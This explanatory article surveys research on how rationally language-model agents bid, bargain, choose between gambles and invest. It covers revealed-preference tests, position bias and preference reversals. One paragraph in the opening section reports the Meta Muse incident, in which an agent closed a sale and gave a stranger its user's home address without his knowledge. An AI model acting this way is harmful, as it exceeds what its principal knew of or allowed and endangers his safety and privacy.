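# Economic rationality of language model agents in auctions, bargaining and investment tasks

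## Delegated economic decisions and the standards they are judged by

The economic rationality of language model agents is the extent to which AI systems that bid, haggle, buy and invest for people and firms make good economic decisions. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. It can also act when it is connected to a browser, a marketplace or a payment service. Researchers mostly test these agents with tasks from experimental economics, such as auctions, bargaining games and choices between gambles. Economic theory gives a definite answer for many of these tasks, so researchers can compare the agent's decision with it.

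Suppose a person tells an agent to buy a used bicycle for at most $80. The agent has to work out what each bicycle is worth to that person. A bicycle listed at $60 costs $95 in total if it needs $35 of repairs to replace a worn chain and two bad tyres. In an online auction, the agent has to bid high enough to avoid losing a bicycle worth having, but low enough that winning still leaves a gain. With a private seller, it has to bargain, and it loses most of its bargaining power if it mentions the $80 limit in its first message. It also has to decide when to stop bargaining and either accept the price or look for another bicycle.

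Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, similarly divides a delegated purchase into search, evaluation, negotiation and acceptance, and includes a spending cap among the limits a buyer may impose. A cap keeps an agent from spending above the limit, but not from overpaying below it. An agent that pays $80, within its cap, to a seller who would have taken $50 has cost its user up to $30.

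People have begun to delegate such purchases, though cautiously. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults had used AI for some shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle a transaction. The article also describes a test in autumn 2026 in which Visa sent 22 shopping agents on 15 trips each to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to suit gaming. The 57% figure measures only whether the product suited the shopper, and an agent can find a suitable product and still overpay. OpenAI's Wallet, unveiled in November 2026, lets agents pay within limits the customer sets.

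An agent can also do harm by accepting a deal too readily. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a computer keyboard in September 2026. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, sent a message that Robb was there. However, Sood (2026) noted at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that Muse might have acted on authorization it already had.

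### Agents and principals

In economics, an agent is anyone who acts for somebody else, as a lawyer does for a client. Here, an agent is a language model that takes actions, such as bidding, making offers or buying, as well as giving answers. The principal is the person or firm the agent acts for, and who bears the gains and losses. Some agents run on a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers.

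Principals rarely see everything their agents do. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a simple model of this problem for AI systems that work for clients. A job produces a result worth Z, which depends on the agent's ability, its effort and chance. The client pays p(Z) and keeps Z − p(Z). Because the client observes neither ability nor effort, the payment can depend only on the result. Economists call the problem of hidden ability adverse selection and the problem of hidden actions, such as effort, moral hazard. Zhang and colleagues point out that many AI services charge by the amount of text a model processes, which rewards needlessly long responses.

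A principal whose agent buys a bicycle for $75 likewise cannot tell whether harder bargaining would have got it for $55. An experimenter who set the seller's lowest acceptable price in advance would know, which is one good reason to study agents in artificial markets before trusting them in real ones.

Instructions are also incomplete because, as *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues, a principal cannot state her preferences in advance for every decision an agent will meet. The model's own tendencies guide the decisions her instructions don't cover, and if those tendencies are inconsistent, somebody can exploit them. For example, an agent might prefer a red bicycle to a blue one, the blue one to a green one, and the green one to the red one, and pay $5 for each swap to a bicycle it prefers. After a trader sells it three swaps, the agent holds the bicycle it started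 with and its principal is $15 poorer. Economists call this a money pump. They look for such inconsistencies with revealed-preference tests, which check whether a set of choices fits one stable ranking.

### Gambles and risk aversion

Most economic decisions have uncertain results, and the usual yardstick for them is expected utility: the average of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Take a choice between $40 for certain and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If every dollar is worth the same to the principal, the flip has an expected utility of

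0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,

which is more than 40, and the agent should take it.

For many people, the first dollars matter more than later ones. A simple way to represent this is to set the utility of an amount equal to its square root, so that $100 has a utility of 10 and $40 about 6.3. A coin flip for $100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so a certain $40 is better. For this principal, any certain sum above $25 beats the flip, since the square root of 25 is 5. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and it is not an error. Buying a bicycle unseen is a similar gamble, and an agent that refuses to do so, even at a price that is favourable on average, may be serving a cautious principal well. The agent makes a mistake if it is cautious in some choices but not in equivalent ones, or if the principal wanted a different attitude to risk.

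Some experiments count only the choice with the highest average payoff as correct, so they score every risk-averse choice as wrong. The same pattern of choices can therefore look like a failure in one study and a reasonable preference in another, depending on what the researchers assumed about the value of money.

### Values, auctions and bargains

An item has a private value when each bidder knows what it is worth to them and that worth does not depend on what others know. A bicycle for one's own use comes close. An item has a common value when it is worth the same to every bidder but each can only estimate that worth, as with a box of unsorted parts that every bidder would resell in the same market. Winners of common-value items can lose money if they ignore that their estimate was probably the highest, a problem known as the winner's curse.

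Auction rules determine how bids affect the price. If three people submit sealed bids of $70, $60 and $45, the highest bidder wins and pays $70 in a first-price auction. In a second-price auction, the same bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, $60. In a clock auction, the price rises step by step and bidders drop out until one is left, so if the three stay in up to the same amounts, the sale ends at about $60. A first-price bidder can profit only by shading, or bidding below the item's value. In a second-price auction, a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but doesn't affect the price they pay if they do.

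How much a bidder should shade its bid depends on how much its rivals shade theirs. Economists handle this with the idea of an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply if the other participants also play their equilibrium strategies, but it may be a poor reply if they do something else.

In bargaining, a buyer's reservation price is the highest price they should accept, and a seller's is the lowest. If the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, any price in between leaves both better off. The $30 difference is the surplus, which a deal divides between them. At $60, the buyer gains $20 and the seller gains $10. At $90, the buyer would lose $10 and should refuse the deal.

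Walking away from a deal is harder for someone who has already spent money on it. A sunk cost is money or effort already spent that no decision can recover. Suppose the agent has paid a mechanic $15 to inspect the bicycle, and the mechanic finds that it needs $30 of repairs. The seller wants $60. Buying and repairing the bicycle would cost another $90, but it would be worth only $80, so the agent should stop. The $15 is gone either way, so it should not affect the decision.

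### From human subjects to market participants

Experimental economists have studied people in auctions, bargaining and investment tasks for decades, and language models entered the field as substitutes for human subjects. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, first drafted in 2023, propose treating a model as *Homo silicus*, a simulated person to whom a researcher can give money, information and preferences. Among other experiments, they rerun a 1986 survey about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. About 82% of the human respondents called the increase unfair or very unfair. When Horton and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 different political outlooks, the left-leaning versions always agreed with that majority, while the conservative and libertarian versions were more tolerant of the increase.

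Such a match is hard to interpret, because the original study may be in the model's training data. Horton and colleagues therefore translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write new versions with different goods and events. They also replaced the GPT-3 results in their first draft with results from newer models and now call the old ones "woefully out-of-date".

Other researchers studied whether models decide well, regardless of how people decide. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) gave an early list of 64 elements this requires, from arithmetic and probability through consistent preferences and indifference to sunk costs to equilibrium play and decisions on behalf of a group. Many elements build on others. Choosing the best reply to an opponent, for instance, requires comparing payoffs. Raman and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions for 49 of the elements,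 graded them by difficulty and tested 14 models on them. Models with fewer than 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, did not reliably beat random guessing. The best model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, did very well up to grade 5 of 13 but no better than chance from grade 9 on, the grade *STEER* gives to finding the best reply.

Those scores are now out of date, and they measured only answers to questions, whereas an agent in a market does more than answer questions. The correct answers also assume that every additional dollar has the same value, so a risk-averse model would score lower. Raman and colleagues say they chose this assumption as a simple reference point and do not think it is right for every circumstance. They let users decide how to grade the answers, and a user may even reward a model for reproducing human biases.

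By 2026 language models were taking part in markets. Walmart uses negotiating agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). Liang and Xu also cite a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and Project Deal, in which Anthropic's Claude models traded employees' belongings. In their experiment, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated supply contracts. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that left one party with a loss in 19.2% of negotiations, while the flagship models accepted no such contracts.

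### Theory, people and the principal's gain

Studies of these agents apply three standards, and often mix them. The first is agreement with theory, measured by how far the agent's decision is from a benchmark, the decision that theory prescribes for the task. The second is resemblance to human subjects. The third is the principal's actual gain, in money or in whatever else the principal wanted.

Resemblance to people is the right standard for a simulated survey respondent but an odd one for a purchasing agent, since people overpay too. Liang and Xu therefore judge delegated bargaining by whether agents advance their principals' economic interests. They still measure results against the theoretical benchmark, because otherwise it is difficult to tell whether a poor result came from a deal that took too long, a price that favoured the other side or a contract nobody should have signed.

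Training can bring a language model closer to one standard while moving it away from another. After a model has learned from raw text, developers usually train it further to give responses that people approve of. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of models from before and after this step, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma, on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The earlier version predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. In single-round games, the further-trained version predicted better, by about four to one, and its predictions were also closer to equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the extra training moves models towards how people ought to act, which improves predictions where people do act that way and worsens them where reciprocity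 and retaliation affect decisions. The experiment tested predictions, so it does not show how the same models would play.

An agent that follows economic theory can also fail its principal. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts $1, so in equilibrium the proposer keeps $99. But human responders often reject such low offers, so an agent that proposes to keep $99 for its principal may well earn nothing.

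Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, measured a loss of this kind in a longer bargaining game with alternating offers. Their agent follows fixed rules and uses no language model when it plays, but it competed against a mixed field of people, language model agents and simple programs. The full version combined equilibrium calculations, statistics on what players in the same position had earned, and safeguards against stubborn opponents. Srivastava and Aqlan then replayed thousands of games with altered versions. On their scoring scale, the full version earned payoffs at about the 57th percentile of earlier play. A version that used only the equilibrium calculations scored at about the 32nd percentile, and roughly a third of its replayed games ended without a deal. Another version copied the field's most common habit, proposing an even split and generally refusing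 anything less, and scored at about the 43rd percentile.

The replayed opponents could not react to the new moves, and for many of the opponents' decisions Srivastava and Aqlan had to estimate what each opponent would have accepted. The replay showed about twice the effect found in a check against live play, so the gaps are probably too large. Equilibrium play still lost, by a smaller margin, in the replays where recorded decisions determined all the opponent's moves.

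## Whether budget and lottery choices fit one utility function

An agent that bids or bargains may do poorly because it misjudges a rival. Budget and lottery choices involve no rivals, so they show more directly whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another. Economists ask whether a single utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome, could explain all of those choices. They don't need to know the function beforehand, which suits language models because nobody wrote down their preferences.

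### The revealed-preference test

Suppose an agent has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea for an office. On Monday, coffee costs $1 a packet and tea costs $2, and the agent buys 2 packets of coffee and 4 of tea. On Tuesday, coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1, and it buys 4 packets of coffee and 2 of tea. Each day's purchase costs the full $10.

At Monday's prices, Tuesday's bundle would have cost 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = $8. The agent could have bought it and had $2 left for more coffee or tea, so if more is always better, it must prefer Monday's bundle. But at Tuesday's prices, Monday's bundle would have cost 2 × 2 + 4 × 1 = $8, so by the same reasoning the agent must prefer Tuesday's bundle. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

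The generalized axiom of revealed preference extends this reasoning to any number of goods and purchases. Buying bundle x directly reveals a preference for x over y if y cost no more at the time. Preferences can also be revealed through a chain: if choices reveal a preference for x over y and for y over z, they reveal one for x over z. The axiom requires that if an agent's choices reveal a preference for x over y, directly or through a chain, then x cost at least as much as y when the agent bought y.

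The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that choices satisfy this axiom if and only if they fit some continuous, concave utility function in which more is always better. (Concave means, roughly, that extra units add less and less.) His theorem turns the question into inequalities. Each purchase needs a utility u and a positive number λ, the value of an extra dollar, such that no other bundle's utility exceeds u by more than λ times the extra money it would have cost. In the example, each bundle would have cost $2 less than the one the agent bought, so

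u(Tuesday) − u(Monday) ≤ −2 × λ(Monday)

u(Monday) − u(Tuesday) ≤ −2 × λ(Tuesday).

Adding the two lines gives 0 on the left and a negative number on the right, which is impossible.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the violations are. A comparison counts only if the bundle the agent passed up cost at most a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which no contradiction remains. With e = 0.9, the limit is $9 of the $10 spent, so both $8 comparisons count and the contradiction stands. With e = 0.75, the limit is $7.50 and neither comparison counts. The boundary is 8/10, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, an agent with a stable goal could have done as well with 20% less money.

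An index of 1 normally means that the choices satisfy the axiom. But Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that the index can be 1 even when the choices break the axiom, if a bundle the agent passed up cost exactly as much as the one it bought. Researchers can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range. The test also covers only choices, so it does not detect preference reversal, in which an agent chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one it turned down.

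### Budget choices since 2023

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave this test to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model that then powered ChatGPT. In each run, the model divided 100 points between two goods in 25 rounds with different prices. There were four versions of the task:

- risk: two accounts, only one of which would pay out
- time: money today and money in a month
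- social: money for the decision maker and money for a stranger
- food: meat and tomatoes

Chen and colleagues ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to a representative US sample of 347 people. The model's average index was at least 0.997 in all four versions, while people averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. Random choice cannot explain the model's scores, since 99.9% of simulated random shoppers broke the axiom.

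But the scores depended on the wording. Chen and colleagues restated the prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left the budgets unchanged. The index fell to 0.901 for risk, 0.884 for time, 0.894 for food and 0.698 for social choices. When the model picked from a list of 11 options instead, its index fell to between 0.780 and 0.908. Both changes also made people less consistent, but by less than the model. In the risk task, the rewording almost eliminated the model's response to prices. The rank correlation between relative prices and relative quantities went from −0.984, close to the strongest possible response, to −0.053. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an even split, when the task looked unfamiliar.

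GPT-3.5 is now outdated, and larger models no longer show some of these weaknesses. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social tasks with OpenAI's GPT-4o (November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. At baseline, the models answered one question at a time, with their earlier answers in view. In other conditions, they answered all 25 questions at once or chose from 21 listed options.

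| Model | Task | One at a time | All at once | Listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | Social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
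| Qwen2.5 7B | Social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The format made almost no difference to the two large models, but the small ones became much less consistent. Wang and colleagues also told the models to act as people of different genders, ages, education levels, ethnicities and occupations, and found no significant effect on the index. However, Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which models followed the axiom much less closely when prompts cast them as specialists, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert.

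Near-perfect scores are partly due to an easy test. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects the axiom to be harder to satisfy in richer settings. The models in Wang and colleagues' baseline condition could also see their earlier choices, which a purchasing agent can't do if it starts a new session for every order.

### Preferences in a model's raw scores

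*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, published in July 2026, put every question in a separate session and measured how strongly a model leaned towards each option. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Before each token, it computes a raw score for every token it could write, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. If the prompt ends with "I choose Option", the odds of A against B are

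exp((score of A − score of B) / τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. At a temperature of 1, equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives A odds of about 7.4 to 1.

Economists have long used the same formula to infer people's utilities from their choices. Researchers can read the scores directly from a model whose internal numbers are public, but they have to estimate them for closed models such as GPT-4o, mostly from repeated answers.

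The study covered twelve models available in June 2026, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and GPT-4o. Each model chose between portfolios described in the prompt by expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. The researchers also showed every menu with the options swapped, to average out any preference for a position. They then ran six tests, each with a top score of 1.

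| Test | What a perfect score requires | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with an option on the menu | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios have equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | The portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely | 1.000 |
| Transitivity | A over B and B over C implies A over C | 0.857–1.000 |
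| Continuity | Gradual changes to a portfolio lead through a point of indifference | 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the others unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The models were coherent about economic content. They favoured better portfolios, reacted smoothly to gradual changes and rarely showed circular preferences. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, with about one in seven chains of preferences ending in a contradiction. Some of these may be noise, because the estimates for Claude came from only 25 answers per pair.

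But features that should be irrelevant affected the models' choices. When both portfolios were identical, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemma 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite each almost always chose the same label. Adding a useless third option also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. If the addition multiplies or divides the odds between them by r, the independence score is 2 / (1 + r). Gemma 4's average score of 0.122 corresponds to an r of about 15.

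Weak preferences raise a model's scores on both reflexivity and independence, so comparisons between models on these scores need some care. A model that chose by coin flip would score 1 on each. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest on both but also had the weakest preferences. A one-point gain in a portfolio's utility moved its raw score by only 0.04, compared with 1.5 for Gemma 4.

The appendix of *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* shows that the position bias can change which portfolio a model chooses. The paper nevertheless argues that the bias has no economic consequence, since either label leads to the same portfolio when the two are identical. For the seven models with public scores, position never decided the choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. When a higher return came with higher risk, however, position alone decided 14% of pairs, and it decided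 42% of pairs designed to be about equally attractive. A principal delegates these judgements, and a seller could exploit the bias by listing its own product in the favoured place.

The researchers also estimated each model's risk aversion. They assumed that a portfolio's utility is

return − β × (standard deviation² + return²),

with the figures in percent and a larger β meaning more risk aversion. All twelve models were risk averse, with β between 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Take a portfolio that returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another that returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. With Qwen's β, their utilities are about 5.6 and 8.8, so the riskier portfolio is better. With Ministral's β, they are about 4.5 and 0.1, so the safer one is better. A client's savings could therefore end up in different portfolios depending on which model the adviser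 happened to use.

These estimates are less stable than a fixed trait would be. When the same options appeared in a compact list, Ministral's β fell to 0.0043, low enough to favour the riskier portfolio in this example. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002.

The main tests allowed one token per answer and no reasoning. In a smaller check, four of the models, all small, explained their reasoning before choosing. Their position bias grew in all four cases, though for Qwen 3 8B it switched to the other option. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the expected utility axioms, but substantially fewer in models that used more tokens for reasoning.

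### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

A choice under uncertainty depends on what the agent wants and on what it thinks will happen. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested the two separately, with six classic psychology questions about preferences and ten about beliefs. They asked twelve models each question 100 times. The models were released between 2022 and 2024, so the scores describe older models.

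In the first part of one preference question, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a guaranteed $500 more and a coin flip for another $1,000. In the second part, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a guaranteed loss of $500 and a coin flip that may lose $1,000. In both parts, the choice is between ending with $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the guaranteed gain in the first part and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in every run, while Llama 3 70B took the guaranteed amount both times.

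Belief questions have correct answers that follow from probability or logic. One tests for the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely, and the four large models answered it correctly in every run. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly correct answers on each of the ten belief questions. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two.

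Across the four model families, preferences and beliefs moved in opposite directions:

| Comparison | Preferences: rational | Preferences: human-like | Beliefs: rational | Beliefs: human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | −23 points | +27 points | +41 points | −33 points |
| Larger against smaller models | −33 points | +22 points (not significant) | +24 points | −16 points |

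The figures are changes in percentage points, and "human-like" means the typical human error.

The same pattern appeared when the models forecast a random series from a chart. When forecasting one step ahead, large models correctly judged how long the effect of a past value lasts, while smaller models overestimated it, as people do. The large models also overestimated it when they forecast five steps ahead.

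Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power improve beliefs. They did not test either explanation. Shapira and colleagues found that training on human feedback brings a model's predictions of human play closer to theory in single-round games, which fits poorly with the first explanation.

The result for preferences comes from only six questions and depends on how they were scored. In the two-part question, a model that gambled both times would be just as consistent, but Bini and colleagues would not count it as rational because they assume risk aversion. They also count ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones, as an error. All four large models showed it in every run. Andrews notes that some people may want this caution in a system that faces real uncertainty.

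Bini and colleagues also tried to correct the errors with prompts. A sentence telling the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, though the second gain was only weakly significant. Telling the model to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

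Bini and colleagues tested two longer versions of the rational-investor prompt on three questions about gains, losses and small probabilities. Adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility brought no improvement. Adding a summary of the errors people make, with an instruction to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points and raised the share of human-like answers by about 20. Bini and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, but models of that period may have copied the errors from the summary.

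### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes training models to be consistent, using violations of the axioms as the measure of error. The idea relies on representation theorems such as Afriat's, under which behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if it fits some well-defined goal or set of beliefs. If a model's choices satisfy all the axioms, no further test of the same choices can show them to be irrational in that sense. The method also needs no human graders to supply correct answers, since a computer can generate budgets, record the model's choices and use 1 minus Afriat's index as a penalty.

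A similar theorem covers probabilities. Suppose an agent puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. It should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 and collects $1 whatever the weather, losing $0.10. These bets form a Dutch book, and the guaranteed loss can serve as the penalty. For choices under uncertainty, Andrews uses a theorem by Echenique and Saito (2015) to check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain an agent's investments. An agent could have coherent beliefs and consistent tastes and still fail this test by ignoring its beliefs when it invests.

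Andrews did not train a model this way, but cites others who improved consistency by training. Most of that evidence concerns probabilities. Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained models on the predictions of a program that updates probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for accurate forecasts and found that the forecasts also contradicted one another less often, although they were not training for consistency.

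*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two levels of risk aversion, then tested its choices on menus it had not seen. The measured β was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001, and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by its standard errors neither does. The misses are small, at 13% and about 1%.

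Training also nearly eliminated the position bias, because the researchers penalized it separately. But in the more risk-averse version, the independence score fell from 0.920 to 0.800, and 5 of 120 chains of preferences became circular. The experiment shows that developers can set a risk attitude within one kind of portfolio choice. It is still unknown whether that attitude carries over to insurance, bargaining or shop purchases.

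### Consistent choices for the wrong goal

Inconsistent choices leave an agent open to exploitation, but consistency does not ensure that it serves its principal well. Afriat's index measures waste against whichever utility function best fits the agent's choices, and that function need not resemble the principal's. In the food task, an agent shopping for a vegetarian could spend every point on meat in all 25 rounds and still have a perfect index of 1.

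A less obvious case is an agent that always splits its points evenly between the two accounts in the risk task. Suppose a point is worth $1 in account A and $2 in account B, and only one account, chosen with equal probability, pays out. The even split earns $50 or $100, an average of $75. Putting all 100 points in B earns nothing or $200, an average of $100. A principal who values every dollar equally therefore loses a quarter of the average gain available from B. Yet the even split also has an index of 1, because it is the best choice at any exchange rate for someone whose utility is the logarithm of money, so a training penalty based on the axioms would not change this agent's behavior.

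The social tasks show how large the gap can be. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight GPT-3.5 put on its own payment, on a scale where 1 is pure selfishness and 0.5 treats both people alike. The weight was 0.512 for the model and 0.735 for people. In Wang and colleagues' dictator game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, GPT-4o gave away $50 every time. Its index in the social budget task was 0.994. Nobody had told these models that the money belonged to a principal, so the results describe their defaults. An agent that kept to such a default while spending a client's money would consistently give half of it away.

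## Preferring one gamble and pricing the other higher

An agent that trades for its principal chooses between options and names prices, such as the lowest offer it would accept or the highest bid it would make. If it prefers one option to another, it should also price that option higher. Revealed-preference tests cover only choices, so they can't show whether an agent's prices match its choices.

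A safe lottery ticket has an 80% chance of paying $10 and a risky one has a 20% chance of paying $40, so each pays $8 on average. If an agent prefers the safe ticket but would sell it for $7.50, while it wants at least $10 for the risky one, economists call this a preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* that people often make such reversals, mostly in this direction.

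### The original experiments

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of gambles and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each gamble. In one pair, the safe gamble offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky one offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs were almost equal, at $3.95 and $3.94. Across six such pairs, the students chose the safe gamble 51% of the time, but in 83% of those cases they asked more for the risky one. When they chose the risky gamble, they asked more for the safe one only 6% of the time.

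Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether careless answers could explain this. They supposed that each student had one true preference per pair but sometimes reported the opposite, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If p is the probability of truly preferring the safe gamble, p × (1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to match the results. It can't be more than 0.25, so no pair of error rates can produce the results.

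On average, the students asked $3.56 more than the expected payoff for the risky gambles and 7 cents less for the safe ones. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people who price a gamble start from the prize and adjust it downwards for the odds, usually by too little. The adjustment needed is tiny for a 99% chance of $4 but large for a 33% chance of $16. People choosing between two gambles have no such starting point. When another group named the most they would pay for each gamble, the overpricing disappeared and reversals became less common.

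The effect persisted with real stakes. Of 14 students who played for money after long instructions, 11 reversed their preferences. Lichtenstein and Slovic later also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, which they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

### How a trader could profit

A trader who knows the agent's answers about the two lottery tickets can make money in three steps:

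1. The trader sells the agent the risky ticket for $10, the agent's own price for it.
2. The trader offers the safe ticket in exchange, and the agent accepts because it prefers the safe one.
3. The trader buys the safe ticket back for $7.50.

The agent again has no ticket, but its principal is $2.50 poorer. The trader has both tickets and can start again.

Lichtenstein and Slovic described this trade to some of their subjects. One student had chosen the safe gamble three times, but his final prices were 400 points for it and 550 for the risky one, so he would have lost 150 points a round. Of the 11 students they interviewed, six changed their answers after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the trade. The other two refused to change anything.

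The trade's first step is weak because it assumes that the agent would pay its own selling price. People usually ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, and an agent might do the same. Another objection is that an agent with foresight would anticipate the third step and refuse the first. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight defeats the standard version of such a trade but argues that other versions still work. The objection also does not apply to an agent that handles each offer in a new session, because it cannot see the sequence.

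Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who constructed money pumps like this one, and Dutch books, against language models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested models' forecasts of events based on stock returns and found that irrelevant details in the prompt could make the forecasts about ten times as incoherent.

A principal can also lose money when no trader exploits the agent's inconsistency. If the agent pays $10 for the risky ticket in an ordinary sale, the principal loses $2 on average.

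### The 2026 choice-and-pricing experiment

In a preregistered 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash Preview answered the same kinds of questions. Twenty-eight pairs matched a safe gamble with a risky one, and their average payoffs were nearly equal or modestly favoured one gamble. Eight more pairs were dominance checks, in which one gamble was plainly better. For each pair, the models chose the gamble they preferred and gave selling prices for both, using a separate call for each of the three answers and leaving the other answers out of the prompt. Each question was asked 10 times in each of three wordings, at both the lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

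The measure of inconsistency combines two rates. Let c be the share of choices that favour the safe gamble, and v the probability that the safe gamble has the higher price, counting ties as half. If the experimenter pairs a random choice with random prices, they disagree with probability

c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v.

Suppose a model chooses the safe gamble 8 times out of 10. Its prices are higher for the safe gamble 30% of the time, higher for the risky one 60% of the time, and equal in the remaining 10%. Then v is 0.35 and the inconsistency is

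0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59.

Some of this inconsistency may come from chance in how choices were paired with prices. But the safe gamble was chosen in 80 of 100 decisions and priced higher in only 35. Even if all 35 are among the 80, the other 45 are inconsistent, so the inconsistency rate is at least 0.45.

These are the averages for the main wording, which gave probabilities as decimals:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
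|---|---|---|
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Safe gamble chosen, risky one priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Risky gamble chosen, safe one priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Minimum forced by the two rates | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The models were rarely inconsistent on the dominance checks, so they could compare gambles when one was plainly better. Their answers conflicted when the gamble with the better chance of winning had the smaller prize.

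All four models were more consistent at the highest reasoning setting. Claude Opus 4.7 improved most and GPT-5.5 least. The cause is hard to identify because a reasoning setting can change several things at once. Visible answers were also almost ten times as long on average, but Gemini improved even though its answers became slightly shorter.

### Noise and separate calls

Random answers would give a total of about 50%, so a total of 48.4% could look like coin flipping. The minimum is better evidence, but it is somewhat inflated because each rate comes from a small number of answers. The number of heads in ten fair coin flips differs from five by 1.2 on average, so even a model that answered at random would show a minimum of 12% or more.

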